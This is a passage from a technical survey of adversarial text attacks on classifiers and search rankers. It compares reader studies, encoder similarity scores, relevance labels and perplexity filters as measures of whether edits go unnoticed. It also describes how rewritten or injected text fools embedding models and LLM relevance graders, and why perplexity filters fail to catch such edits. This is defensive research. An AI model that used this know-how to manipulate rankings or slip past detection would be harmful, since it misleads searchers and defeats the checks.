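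Students searching for TextFooler's edits could sometimes find them. A student who picked at random among, say, 50 paragraphs would be right 2% of the time, far below the observed 7 of 27 (26%).

The substitutions also did not always preserve the meaning. In the paper's example sentence, TextFooler changes "The model can also be used" to "The paragon can also be used", which is absurd. BERT-Attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reads naturally but reverses the meaning. A reader who doesn't already know the subject has no reason to question the second change, as with the changed number in the rice passage.

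### Why the studies disagree

Lin's students mostly failed to find TextFooler's edits, while readers in the Dyrmishi study suspected 61.5% of the reviews it had altered. Both studies took the attack from the same software library, which Mozes and colleagues also used, so TextFooler offers a fairly direct comparison.

| Study | Warning | Text | Task | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | some texts are computer-altered | up to 50 words | judge one text | 61.5% suspected, against 21.4% of all originals |
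| Mozes and colleagues | none described | film reviews | rate naturalness | 0.67 points below originals |
| Lin and colleagues, first stage | one of two papers is edited | research papers | choose between two | 10 of 16 correct |
| Lin and colleagues, second stage | this paper is edited, and how | research papers | find the paragraph | 7 of 27 correct |

A warning might only make readers more suspicious of everything, or it might make them read more carefully. IDEM's annotators understood ranking attacks, but they were worse at telling altered texts from originals than the ordinary readers in the Dyrmishi study.

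Warnings can't explain the conflicting results on TextFooler, because the readers given the most specific warning had the most trouble. A specific warning does seem to help readers find errors they can recognise on sight. With DeepWordBug, 16 of 29 students couldn't say which of two papers contained the misspellings, but once students knew to look for misspellings, 24 of 25 found the right paragraph. The task also changed between the stages, so the warning may not account for all of the improvement. None of these studies measured the effect of a warning by giving the same texts to a warned group and an unwarned group.

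Text length is a better explanation. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had replaced words in a text. The texts were film reviews, which average 258 words in the full collection, and news items, which average 43. The attack replaced about 3% of the words in the reviews and about 15% in the news items, or six to eight words in either case.

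The rating rose from 2.18 for original news items to 3.16 for edited ones, and from 2.59 to 3.14 for reviews. The reviews were six times as long as the news items but had roughly the same number of changes, and their rating rose a little over half as much. Length may not explain the whole difference, because film reviews and news also differ in style, and the original reviews already looked more suspicious than the original news items.

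Meng and Wattenhofer also checked workers' attention by sometimes showing them the same text twice when asking how similar two texts were. The identical news items scored 4.96 out of 5, but the identical reviews scored only 4.13. People evidently don't compare long texts word by word, even when the question requires it, which is probably why so many of Lin's students couldn't use the clean paper in front of them.

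The task matters too, since a reader can judge a whole text without looking closely at any particular word. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers an 11-word fragment before and after the edit, with the changed word highlighted, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's scored above 5 on a 7-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

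These errors add up over a text. If 24% of substitutions keep the meaning, independently of one another, a text with three substitutions has a 0.24³, or about 1.4%, chance of keeping its meaning throughout. Using the actual distribution of edits per text, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is crude, and one loose synonym need not make a document misleading. They also asked about meaning, so the study doesn't measure how often readers would notice the edits unaided. It does show that people who miss a substitution in a long text will often object to it once someone points it out.

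### From reviews and papers to web pages

MS MARCO passages are about as long as the reviews in the Dyrmishi study, so results on short reviews are relevant to attacks on passages, with some allowance for the lighter edits. Full documents average more than four times the length of the film reviews in Meng and Wattenhofer's collection. For these, results on long reviews and research papers are the better guide, and they suggest that most readers would miss fifteen scattered synonyms. PRADA's results in the ranking papers only partly fit this pattern, because Liu and colleagues' panel often noticed its edits in full documents too.

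The style of web pages probably helps the attacker, because they are often written as carelessly as film reviews. Odd words should have stood out in the formal prose of research papers, yet Lin's students still overlooked most substitutions. Readers of a medical or legal page might be less forgiving than Mozes and colleagues' raters, but neither that study nor Dyrmishi and colleagues' tested formal text.

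The biggest difference between these experiments and real search is that searchers skim for an answer, with no warning and no questionnaire, so they probably notice changed words less often than the participants did. But searchers may skim most of a page and still read the two sentences that answer their question very closely. A ranking attack has some reason to edit those sentences, since they often matter most to the ranker. A changed word there would then get about as much scrutiny as a word in a 50-word review. To measure this, an experimenter would have to give people a real question and a page to answer it from, say nothing about attacks, and ask only afterwards whether anything on the page had looked wrong.

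## Semantic similarity scores and relevance labels

Reader studies are slow and expensive, so papers on ranking attacks also use automatic scores as proxies for human judgement. One common proxy measures how similar in meaning the perturbed document is to the original. Wu and colleagues adapted it to ranking attacks because earlier work on editing documents to change their rank had relied on human judges, and they wanted measures that made methods easier to compare.

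### From a text to a similarity score

Their scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that Google developed to turn a text into a vector. *Measuring a Texts Fairness Dimensions Using Machine Learning* (2021) gives the vector's length as 512 numbers. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which introduced the encoder, offers two versions, and *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) summarises how they work. The faster version, a deep averaging network, averages the vectors of the single words and of each pair of neighbouring words, then passes the average through a simple neural network. The slower version, a Transformer like BERT, adjusts each word's vector to fit the words around it before averaging. The Transformer is more accurate, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length.

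To compare two texts, a program encodes each one and takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for identical texts and 0 for vectors at right angles. Researchers studying ranking attacks often multiply it by 100.

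The cosine changes little when the angle is small. It falls from 1 to 0.985 over the first 10 degrees, then to 0.940 at 20 degrees and 0.866 at 30. *Are Classes Clusters?* notes that the encoder's developers got better results on similarity tests using the angle instead of its cosine.

Wu and colleagues define similarity using the Transformer version of the encoder but compute their scores with the averaging version, because it encodes long documents quickly. According to *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022), the encoder is meant for phrases, sentences and short paragraphs. The average MS MARCO document is far longer.

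The PRADA paper uses similarity in three ways:

- The document-level score is a single cosine between the whole original and the whole perturbed document.
- The sentence-level score is the average of the cosines between matching sentences in the two versions.
- The word-level threshold limits which words the attack may use. The vector of a replacement must have a cosine of at least 0.5 with the vector of the word it replaces.

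The word-level threshold uses a separate set of vectors, called counter-fitted, which researchers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

PRADA's algorithm, as printed, does not enforce the minimum similarity ε from the formal definition of the attack. It accepts any permitted replacement that improves the rank, and the implementation details give no value for ε. In practice, the word-level threshold and a cap on the number of words that can be replaced (50 in a document, 20 in a passage) appear to limit the changes. The document and sentence scores measure the perturbed text afterwards.

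### The narrow range of PRADA's scores

The paper compares PRADA with ten cruder edits. This table lists the document-level score for some of them and the share of words each one changed.

| Edit | MS MARCO documents: words changed | Score | MS MARCO passages: words changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 4.0% | 95.2 | 7.8% | 93.2 |
| Last words replaced by their nearest neighbours | 13.0% | 94.7 | 24.5% | 86.2 |
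| Text pasted in from higher-ranked documents | 12.9% | 91.2 | 24.3% | 86.8 |
| First words replaced at random | 13.0% | 90.9 | 24.5% | 78.1 |
| Query-term repetition | 12.8% | 87.9 | 24.0% | 85.6 |
| Key words replaced at random | 13.0% | 87.4 | 24.5% | 74.2 |

(A nearest neighbour is the word with the most similar vector. An algorithm called TextRank picked the key words.)

The eleven methods' semantic similarity scores on documents all fall between 87.4 and 95.2. Repetition scores only 7.3 points below PRADA, even though Wu and colleagues' labellers detected Repetition 94% of the time and judged PRADA's documents unattacked almost as often as the originals. The table gives no score for two unrelated documents, so we can't tell how low a bad score would be.

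The order of the scores also doesn't reliably show what people would notice. Replacing the last 50 words of a document with their nearest neighbours scores within half a point of PRADA, although a reader who got that far would probably notice 50 odd words in a row. On passages, repeating the query scores higher than every kind of random replacement, none of which scores above 80.5. Repetition keeps the words on topic, which seems to be enough for a higher score from the encoder.

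PRADA's lead comes from changing fewer words. It loses 4.8 points by changing 4.0% of a document's words, or 1.2 points per percent. Repetition loses about 0.9 points per percent, and the nearest-neighbour edit in the table loses 0.4. These ratios assume that the loss is proportional to the number of changes, which is only roughly true. Still, PRADA's substitutions probably disturb the text more per word than the crude ones, perhaps because the words that most affect a ranker also affect the encoder.

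Wu and colleagues also ran PRADA without its synonym step, so it inserted whichever words were nearest to the attack's target vectors. The score fell from 95.2 to 92.5 on documents, which the paper does not mark as significant, and from 93.2 to 82.6 on passages, which it does. On long texts, the score depends little on whether the replacements are synonyms.

### Why one changed word barely moves the score

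Suppose the encoder did nothing but average word vectors. In a text of n words with average u, replacing one word adds (w′ − w)/n to the average, where w and w′ are the vectors of the old and new words. Only the part of w′ − w at right angles to u turns the average in a new direction. If that part has length a, the cosine between the old and new averages is approximately

1 − a² / (2n²‖u‖²).

Because n is squared, the effect of one word shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Suppose a is twice the length of u, which is plausible because averaging word vectors that point in different directions partly cancels them out. One replacement then gives a cosine of about 0.98 for a 10-word sentence, 0.9994 for a 58-word passage and 0.99999 for a 385-word document.

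The real encoder is more sensitive than this, presumably because the network that processes the average can magnify small differences. PRADA's 15 or so changes per document lower the score by 4.8 points, or about 0.3 points each. In passages, its four or five changes lower it by 6.8 points, or about 1.5 each. Even so, one wrong word in a document changes the score about as much as one harmless synonym.

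Scoring each sentence separately should make a local change easier to see, but averaging the scores hides it. If one sentence in a 20-sentence document drops to 0.6 and the other 19 are unchanged and score 1, the average is 0.98. PRADA's sentence-level scores (96.2 on documents and 93.1 on passages) are within a point of its document-level scores. The lowest sentence score in each document would be more informative, but Wu and colleagues do not report it.

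Some of the most harmful edits change very little that the encoder can measure:

- Negation often takes one short, common word. Adding "not" to "this plant is safe for cats" reverses the advice but adds one vector to an average.
- Antonyms tend to appear in the same contexts, so ordinary word vectors put them close together. Morris and colleagues give the example of comparing thee to a winter's day. Counter-fitted vectors help with antonyms but only at the word level.
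- Numbers behave in much the same way, as with the changed storage time in the rice passage.

Word order also has little effect on the averaging version. "Take the tablet before food, not after" and "take the tablet after food, not before" contain the same words and share half of their neighbouring word pairs. Wu and colleagues do not report separate scores for any of these cases, so the size of the effect in their documents is unknown.

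### Thresholds that people agree with

Rejecting edits by cosine similarity requires a threshold, and Morris and colleagues used human judgements to find one. They sort the conditions an edited text may have to meet into four kinds: keeping the meaning, adding no grammatical errors, staying close to the original spelling, and not looking modified. They then tested two published word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on review classifiers, using 1,000 examples from each dataset.

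Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which introduced GeneticAttack, had reported that people in its own study found the edited texts similar to the originals. The two results are compatible if raters took "similar" loosely, as Morris and colleagues warn they may. In one text about a film, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

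A grammar checker found more errors after the edit in 38% of cases overall (50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack). *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combines automatic measures with human judgements, likewise concludes that most attacks fool their classifiers but often produce unnatural language and fail to preserve the original label.

TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the vectors of swapped words, and GeneticAttack required 0.75. Based on the surveys, Morris and colleagues raised the word threshold to 0.9 and required 0.98 between sentence vectors. They built these limits and the grammar checker into an adjusted version of TextFooler. Its edits averaged 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18 for meaning on three sets of reviews.

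The attack's success rate then fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. Morris and colleagues removed the limits one at a time to see which mattered most. The success rate rose to 53–87% without the word threshold and to 23–45% without the sentence threshold. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

This is a concern for PRADA, which uses TextFooler's original word threshold of 0.5. Wu and colleagues do not report results for a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold may hurt a ranking attack less than a classification attack, because a ranking attack succeeds if the document moves up a single place. PRADA's 95.2 also can't be compared directly with the 0.98 threshold, because cosines from different encoders and from texts of different lengths are not on the same scale.

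With strict thresholds, people could still detect some edits. On film reviews, they told edited texts from originals with 69.2% accuracy before the thresholds were tightened and 58.8% after, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What later encoders have changed

Newer encoders' similarity scores match human ratings more closely. The match is usually measured by correlation on the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues quote 0.782 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.865 for a version of BERT trained on the task. But the benchmark includes pairs that differ a great deal, whereas an original and its perturbed version are nearly always very similar. An encoder can therefore rank pairs well across the whole range and still distinguish poorly between a synonym and a wrong number.

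*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) looks for edits that fool the similarity measure itself. It reports that the Universal Sentence Encoder works as a constraint on attacks, while the newer BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's vectors for their words, is almost useless.

More recent models built for search also rank passages highly when they contain text that does not belong. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested five embedding models, which rank passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. They took the passage that each model ranked first, added a random sentence from another passage to the end, and put the result into a collection of 8.8 million passages. The altered passage reached the top five in 54% to 84% of cases, depending on the model, and came first, ahead of the original, in 7% to 23%.

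An average MS MARCO passage has 3.5 sentences, so the added sentence makes up roughly a fifth of the new text. The experiment measures how close the text is to a query, not to the original passage, so it is only indirect evidence about similarity scores. It suggests, though, that a modern model's vector for a passage can change little when a fifth of the text is about something else. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

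### Why a faithful copy can look out of place

Similarity compares the perturbed document with the original. A relevance label records how well the document answers a query, and the original plays no part in it. Tamber and Lin use a common four-point scale, based on the guidelines for human assessors in a shared evaluation of search systems:

- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.
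- 2, highly relevant: it has some answer, but the answer may be unclear or hidden among other information.
- 1, related: it seems related to the query but does not answer it.
- 0, irrelevant: it has nothing to do with the query.

A page about choosing a rice cooker might rank 60th for "how long does cooked rice last in the fridge". If an attacker replaces a dozen words with synonyms, the page could jump to rank 3 with its meaning intact and every sentence still reading well. The searcher would then find a rice cooker guide between two pages that answer the question. The better the attack preserves the page's meaning, the more certain it is that the page answers the query as poorly as it did at rank 60. A similarity score near 100 does not measure this mismatch, and a reader who sees the page without the query and the other results has no reason to notice it.

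In the PRADA experiments, Wu and colleagues attacked documents ranked between 11th and 100th. They note that these documents are unlikely to be relevant because each query has only one relevant document. They did not collect relevance grades after the edits.

### When an edit improves the answer

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, did collect such labels. Their program replaces one sentence of a document with a sentence from a page that ranks above it for the same query. The ranker was an older, non-neural model that combines 25 text features. They call their method legitimate optimisation because it is meant to raise a document's rank without lowering its quality.

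The researchers trained the program to make changes that people would miss. In one task, five crowdworkers saw the document before and after the edit, with the swapped sentence highlighted, and had to pick the original. In another, five workers saw only the edited document, were told that it contained a replaced passage, and had to find it. The coherence score was higher when more workers failed, and the training combined this score with the gain in rank. These tasks measure whether a change stands out, and do so much more directly than cosine similarity does.

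The main comparison used 113 documents that students had written for a ranking competition. Five crowdworkers judged each document, and it counted as relevant or of high quality if at least three of them said so. The reported shares correspond to these counts:

| Version of the documents | High quality | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 113 of 113 | 93 of 113 |
| Edited by the program | 111 of 113 | 112 of 113 |
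| Revised by the students themselves | 112 of 113 | 90 of 113 |

(All the unedited documents were of high quality because Goren and colleagues had excluded the others.)

The edits made the documents more relevant, and the difference was statistically significant. That makes sense, because a sentence from a higher-ranked page often answers the query. Many of these documents therefore deserved their higher rankings, and the edits would not count as attacks. Part of the gain may come from differences in how strict the annotators were, though, because the quality labels for the unedited documents, and probably the relevance labels too, came from an earlier competition. In a smaller live competition with 15 queries, Goren and colleagues had all the documents labelled for the experiment, and the number of relevant documents was 13 both before and after the program's first edit.

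When the program kept revising the same documents, their quality fell with each round, partly because it sometimes inserted the same sentence twice. By the third round, annotators still rated 85% of them as high quality, and relevance had not fallen. *CHASE* (2026) studies this kind of drift over 20 rounds, with documents adapting to a fixed ranking system. Quality remained fairly stable in several subject areas, but a high rank became a less reliable sign of quality. Most tests of imperceptibility edit each document only once, so they would miss such gradual changes.

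### Relevant passages with a foreign sentence

A good passage with a random sentence injected still answers the query and deserves a high rank, but the added sentence doesn't belong there. Tamber and Lin asked two language models to grade such passages on the four-point scale. When the random sentence came first, GPT-4o gave 53.2% of the passages a 3 and 97.9% at least a 2. Llama-3.1, a much smaller model, gave 22.6% a 3 and 59.5% at least a 2. With two random sentences instead of one, GPT-4o's figures rose slightly, to 55.7% and 99.0%.

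Tamber and Lin count a grade of 2 or more as a successful attack under their looser criterion. But the definition of a 2 allows for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fairly describes these passages. Only a grade of 3 is clearly wrong under the scale, because a passage with a random sentence in it is not dedicated to the query. Tamber and Lin did not have people grade the altered passages, so there is no human figure to compare with the 53.2%.

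Telling GPT-4o not to give a 3 to passages with random content cut the share of 3s from about 42% to about 10%, averaged over different positions and numbers of sentences. About 90% of the passages still got at least a 2, which the new rule allows. The stricter prompt also made ordinary grading less accurate, raising GPT-4o's average distance from human grades from 0.56 to 0.64 points on one set of queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on another.

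A relevance scale has no grade for tampering, so a program that detects injected text needs a different kind of training. Tamber and Lin trained a classifier on passages with and without insertions. On the two MS MARCO query sets, it missed less than 1% of the random sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary passages. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 106,000 passages in the whole collection. A second classifier, whose only training examples of injected text were hateful sentences, missed about a quarter of the random ones.

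Relevance labels from a language model can also be unreliable when an edit adds the query to a passage. Inserting the query or its key words into an unrelated passage almost never fooled GPT-4o. But when Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, the model raised 46% of them to a 3 and lowered about 6% to a 1 or 0, although the query adds no information to the answer. Researchers who use such a model to check whether a ranking attack left relevance unchanged may therefore record an improvement that no searcher would notice.

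## Language-model perplexity as a measure of fluency

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Perplexity summarises how probable the actual tokens were. Unlike a similarity score, it can be computed from the page and a language model alone, without the original document, which a search engine may not have. Researchers therefore use perplexity both to report how fluent their edited texts are and to filter out suspicious ones.

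For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N, the formula is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

The term −ln p is a token's surprisal, measured in nats, and it grows as the token becomes less probable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal.

Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities to the sentence "Rice keeps for four days":

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
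| Rice | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| keeps | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| for | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| four | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| days | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The surprisals add up to 14.73 and average 2.95, so the perplexity is exp(2.95), or about 19. A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 19 would get the same score. Nearly half of the total comes from the first word, which has no context to make it predictable.

Suppose "persists" replaces "keeps" and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, which is 20 times lower. This adds 3 nats to the total negative log-probability and 0.6 to the average per token, so the perplexity rises from 19 to about 35.

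### How length dilutes an edit

The same arithmetic works for any substitution. If m of the N tokens each become D nats less probable, the total surprisal rises by mD and the average by mD/N, so the edit multiplies the perplexity by

exp(mD/N).

A wrong word can also make the next words less predictable, and D should include that effect.

If D = 3, as in the rice sentence, 20 changes in a 58-token passage multiply the perplexity by exp(60/58), or about 2.8. Forty-five changes in a 1,129-token document multiply it by exp(135/1129), or about 1.13. These lengths are the MS MARCO averages, with each word counted as one token. Forty-five changes affect 4% of the document's words, which is PRADA's reported rate. If PRADA in fact changes only about 15 words per document, as seems likelier, the factor is 1.04.

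An edit of that size is therefore easy to detect in a passage but nearly undetectable in a long document. A 4% or even 13% rise in perplexity isn't useful for detecting an edit, because unedited documents differ from one another by much more than that.

### Perplexity in the IDEM experiment

Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to measure perplexity on two groups of 5,000 MS MARCO passages. One group came from positions 51 to 100 in the ranker's list, and the other came from the bottom of a list of about a thousand. The attacks in this table had access to a good imitation of the ranker.

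| Passages | Originally ranked 51–100 | Originally at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 37.3 | 50.5 |
| IDEM, choosing among up to 100 sentences | 36.2 | 54.6 |
| Query placed at the start | 45.4 | 67.5 |
| PAT | 50.9 | 71.4 |
| PRADA | 94.4 | 154.4 |
| Brittle-BERT | 107.9 | 152.5 |

PRADA multiplied the average perplexity by 2.5 in the higher-ranked group and by 3.1 in the other. Chen and colleagues let it change up to 20 tokens per passage. If it changed all 20 in a 58-token passage, a factor of 2.5 implies that each change added about 2.7 nats to the passage's negative log-likelihood on average. With fewer changes, each would have added more. This is a rough estimate, because a few passages with extreme scores can raise the average perplexity.

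The unedited passages at the bottom of the list have an average perplexity of 50.5, almost the same as PAT's edited passages in the higher-ranked group. A threshold low enough to catch a typical PAT passage would therefore flag many ordinary ones. Placing the query at the start raised perplexity by only about a fifth in the higher-ranked group, although the annotators noticed this edit more often than any other. A question in front of a passage is grammatical, and its words are not especially improbable.

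IDEM's score of 36.2 is slightly below that of the originals. Inserting K tokens with an average surprisal of g into a text of N tokens with an average surprisal of h gives a new average of

(Nh + Kg)/(N + K),

if the rest of the text keeps its old probabilities. Any sentence more predictable than the passage around it lowers the score, whatever the sentence says. For a 12-token sentence to bring a 58-token passage down from 37.3 to 36.2, it needs a perplexity of only about 31.

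IDEM generates its sentences with BART, a language model that fills in blanks. At each step, it samples from the 50 tokens that are most probable under BART. Text produced this way rarely contains a very improbable word, so it will usually have low perplexity under another language model too. The original passages were written by people and contain slogans, lists and typing errors, which can raise their perplexity. An inserted sentence's lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that it would look natural to a reader.

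IDEM's low scores are better explained by language models' general tendency to choose probable words than by GPT-2 giving lower scores to text from a model like itself. When Chen and colleagues ran IDEM with a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained to fill in blanks, its passages scored 41.5, higher than BART's. The extra training may have changed the model too much for the similarity to matter.

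The advantage disappeared for passages at the bottom of the list, where IDEM scored 54.6 against 50.5 for the originals. Those passages probably have little to do with the query, so a sentence connecting the two has to use words that do not fit the passage.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

Perplexity also changes for reasons that have little to do with fluency. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a large version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts from selected Wikipedia articles. They assumed that all the texts were well written, so a good measure of quality should have given them similar scores.

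Texts shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer texts scored lower. In one example, two neighbouring sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately and 60.6 together. Averaging the surprisals of the separate sentences would give a perplexity of about 107. The combined score is lower still because the first sentence makes the words of the second easier to predict. Wang and colleagues found that scores became relatively stable above 100 tokens, but a typical MS MARCO passage is shorter than that.

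Extra length can lower perplexity even when the added text is worthless. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), a sensible Chinese sentence has a perplexity of 17.21, but putting a long run of nonsense words in front of it reduces the score to 5.85.

Repetition has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each text once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 36, and only 2.4% of the texts got a higher score. After three repetitions the average was 14. A few texts with very high scores must have raised the starting average, since the standard deviation was 3,546. Their effect is clearest in the test that repeated only the last token, where the average fell to 235 even though 70% of the texts scored higher than before. Average perplexity alone can therefore mislead readers about what happened to most documents.

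*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports a similar problem with a newer scoring model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model's perplexity scores did not match ratings of coherence, and the paper suggests that highly repetitive text was the reason. If a token has already appeared 20 times in a row, a model will assign a high probability to the same token coming next.

A perplexity filter could miss query-term repetition, the attack that Wu and colleagues' labellers found easiest to spot. If a page repeats "does do government" for fifty words, surprisal is high at the start of the run, but each further repetition is easier to predict.

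Perplexity is sensitive to punctuation. Removing the last punctuation mark from each Wikipedia text raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. The increase from removing the last mark is proportionally larger than the one PAT caused in Chen and colleagues' experiment, though the Wikipedia averages again depend heavily on a few short texts. Web passages often lack a final full stop because they are excerpts from longer pages or end with a menu item.

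### Names, topics and plausible errors

A sentence can also be improbable because of its topic. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) compares "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but a language model will most likely give the second a lower probability because Tuvalu appears less often in the model's training text.

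Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, put this in a formula. The probability of a string of words s is

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m),

where m is a message that somebody might want to express, g records whether they expressed it grammatically, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. A probable message can make up for bad grammar. GPT-2 gave a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people write about a single moon far more often than about several.

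A page about a rare disease or a small company will therefore tend to have a higher perplexity than an equally well-written page about a common recipe. Conversely, changing "four days" to "five days" in the rice passage gives the reader a different answer but should barely alter the perplexity, since both numbers are plausible after "keeps for".

### How well probability tracks human judgement

Despite these problems, language-model probabilities are related to how people judge sentences. In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) compared human ratings of acceptability with probabilities from several language models. The sentences had been machine-translated into another language and back, which introduced errors. The ratings and probabilities correlated strongly once the researchers adjusted the probabilities for factors such as sentence length and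 word frequency.

Kann and colleagues tested whether the result held for judging computer-written text. They took 2,955 outputs from four programs that shorten sentences and short paragraphs, each with three to five human fluency ratings on a scale from 1 to 3. They then compared the ratings with three scores. One was perplexity, and another was the average log-probability per token. The last was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

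SLOR(s) = (1/N) [ln P(s) − Σ ln p(wᵢ)].

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability of a token without context, which depends only on how common the token is. Subtracting these terms keeps a rare word such as "Tuvalu" from lowering the score simply because it is rare.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings, model of whole words | Correlation, model of word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.325 | 0.344 |
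| Average log-probability | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| SLOR | 0.454 | 0.437 |

(The table ignores the signs of the correlations. Low perplexity goes with high ratings.)

Perplexity did worse than every other measure Kann and colleagues tried, including scores that count the words shared with a human-written summary. It had a correlation of 0.325 with the human ratings and accounted for about 11% of their variation. The raters agreed only modestly with one another (weighted kappa 0.337), so no automatic score could have done very well.

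Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so the two measures always rank texts the same way for fluency. Perplexity does worse on linear correlation because the exponential stretches the differences between bad scores, so the points follow a straight line less closely. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by reporting the average surprisal (the negative average log-probability) or the median perplexity.

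Chen and colleagues cite Kann and colleagues to support the claim that lower perplexity means better fluency. Kann and colleagues did find a correlation in that direction, but they mainly recommend using SLOR instead. SLOR would have a drawback as a test for word substitution, however, because it makes allowance for rare words, and substitution attacks often replace a common word with a rare one.

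More recent work by Hu and colleagues explains when probabilities can be trusted. They used about 280,000 sentence pairs in English or Chinese, most of which matched a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered ungrammatical one. In English pairs of this kind, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B each gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. In separate sets of sentences that people had rated, the difference in probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in ratings. In English, this correlation was weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning.

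Hu and colleagues got much poorer results when they mixed all the English sentences together and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical by score alone. None of the scores exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency. A larger model does not seem to remove the difficulty, since Llama-3-70B has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The difficulty arises because sentences vary so much in content.

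In a ranking experiment, the researcher has the original of every perturbed document and can compare the perplexity of each pair, which removes most of the influence of topic and names. A search engine seeing a page for the first time has to use a fixed threshold, which was harder in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A gap in average perplexity between original and perturbed passages, as in the IDEM paper, is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter would work.

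Language models may represent grammar better than their output probabilities indicate. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probe did this relatively well on a standard set of test sentences, while log-probability did not do so reliably. The probe's scores and log-probability were only moderately correlated. The experiment tested single sentences with grammatical errors, so it is unclear how much a probe would help detect a fluent but inappropriate synonym in a long page.

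### A calibrated filter on full documents

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, ran a perplexity filter as it might operate in practice. They studied search systems in which a language model writes an answer and cites the documents it used. An attacker can rewrite a page to make it more likely to be cited, for instance by adding statistics and an authoritative tone. The rewrites kept the original facts but changed whole documents rather than swapping a few words.

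For each of 88 test queries, Li and colleagues collected ten web documents and rewrote one of them with each of seven methods, producing 616 rewritten documents. They set the threshold at 45.63, the 99th percentile of GPT-2 perplexity for 120 unedited documents from other queries. A threshold chosen this way should flag about 1% of ordinary documents.

| Documents | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
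| Rewritten by an attack | 15 of 616 | 2.4% |
| Unedited | 252 of 5,544 | 4.5% |

The filter flagged unedited documents at nearly twice the rate of rewritten ones. The count of 5,544 includes each unedited document seven times, once for each attack method. The filter flagged 36 of the 792 distinct documents, a false-positive rate more than four times the intended 1%. The threshold was probably too low because the 99th percentile of 120 scores depends on the two or three highest, so a different sample of 120 pages could have produced quite a different threshold.

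The rewritten documents all derive from 88 pages, so the gap between 2.4% and 4.5% is less certain than the counts suggest. But the figures give no evidence that the filter can distinguish rewritten documents from ordinary ones. The filter also had a negligible effect on the attacks. On average, the five language models in the experiment cited the rewritten document in 50.3% of answers without any defence and in 50.0% with the filter.

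A filter that flags only high perplexity is badly suited to detecting pages rewritten by a language model, because the rewriting is likely to make the text more predictable. Word substitution raises perplexity, but in long documents the increase is too small for the filter to work well. If substitution multiplies perplexity by 1.04, a document would cross a threshold of 45.63 only if the original already scored about 44 or more. With a factor of 1.13, the original would need to score about 40 or more.

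Li and colleagues' threshold would not work for passages either. Chen and colleagues' unedited passages from the bottom of the ranking have an average perplexity of 50.5, so a filter with that threshold would flag many of them.

### Which text goes into the calculation

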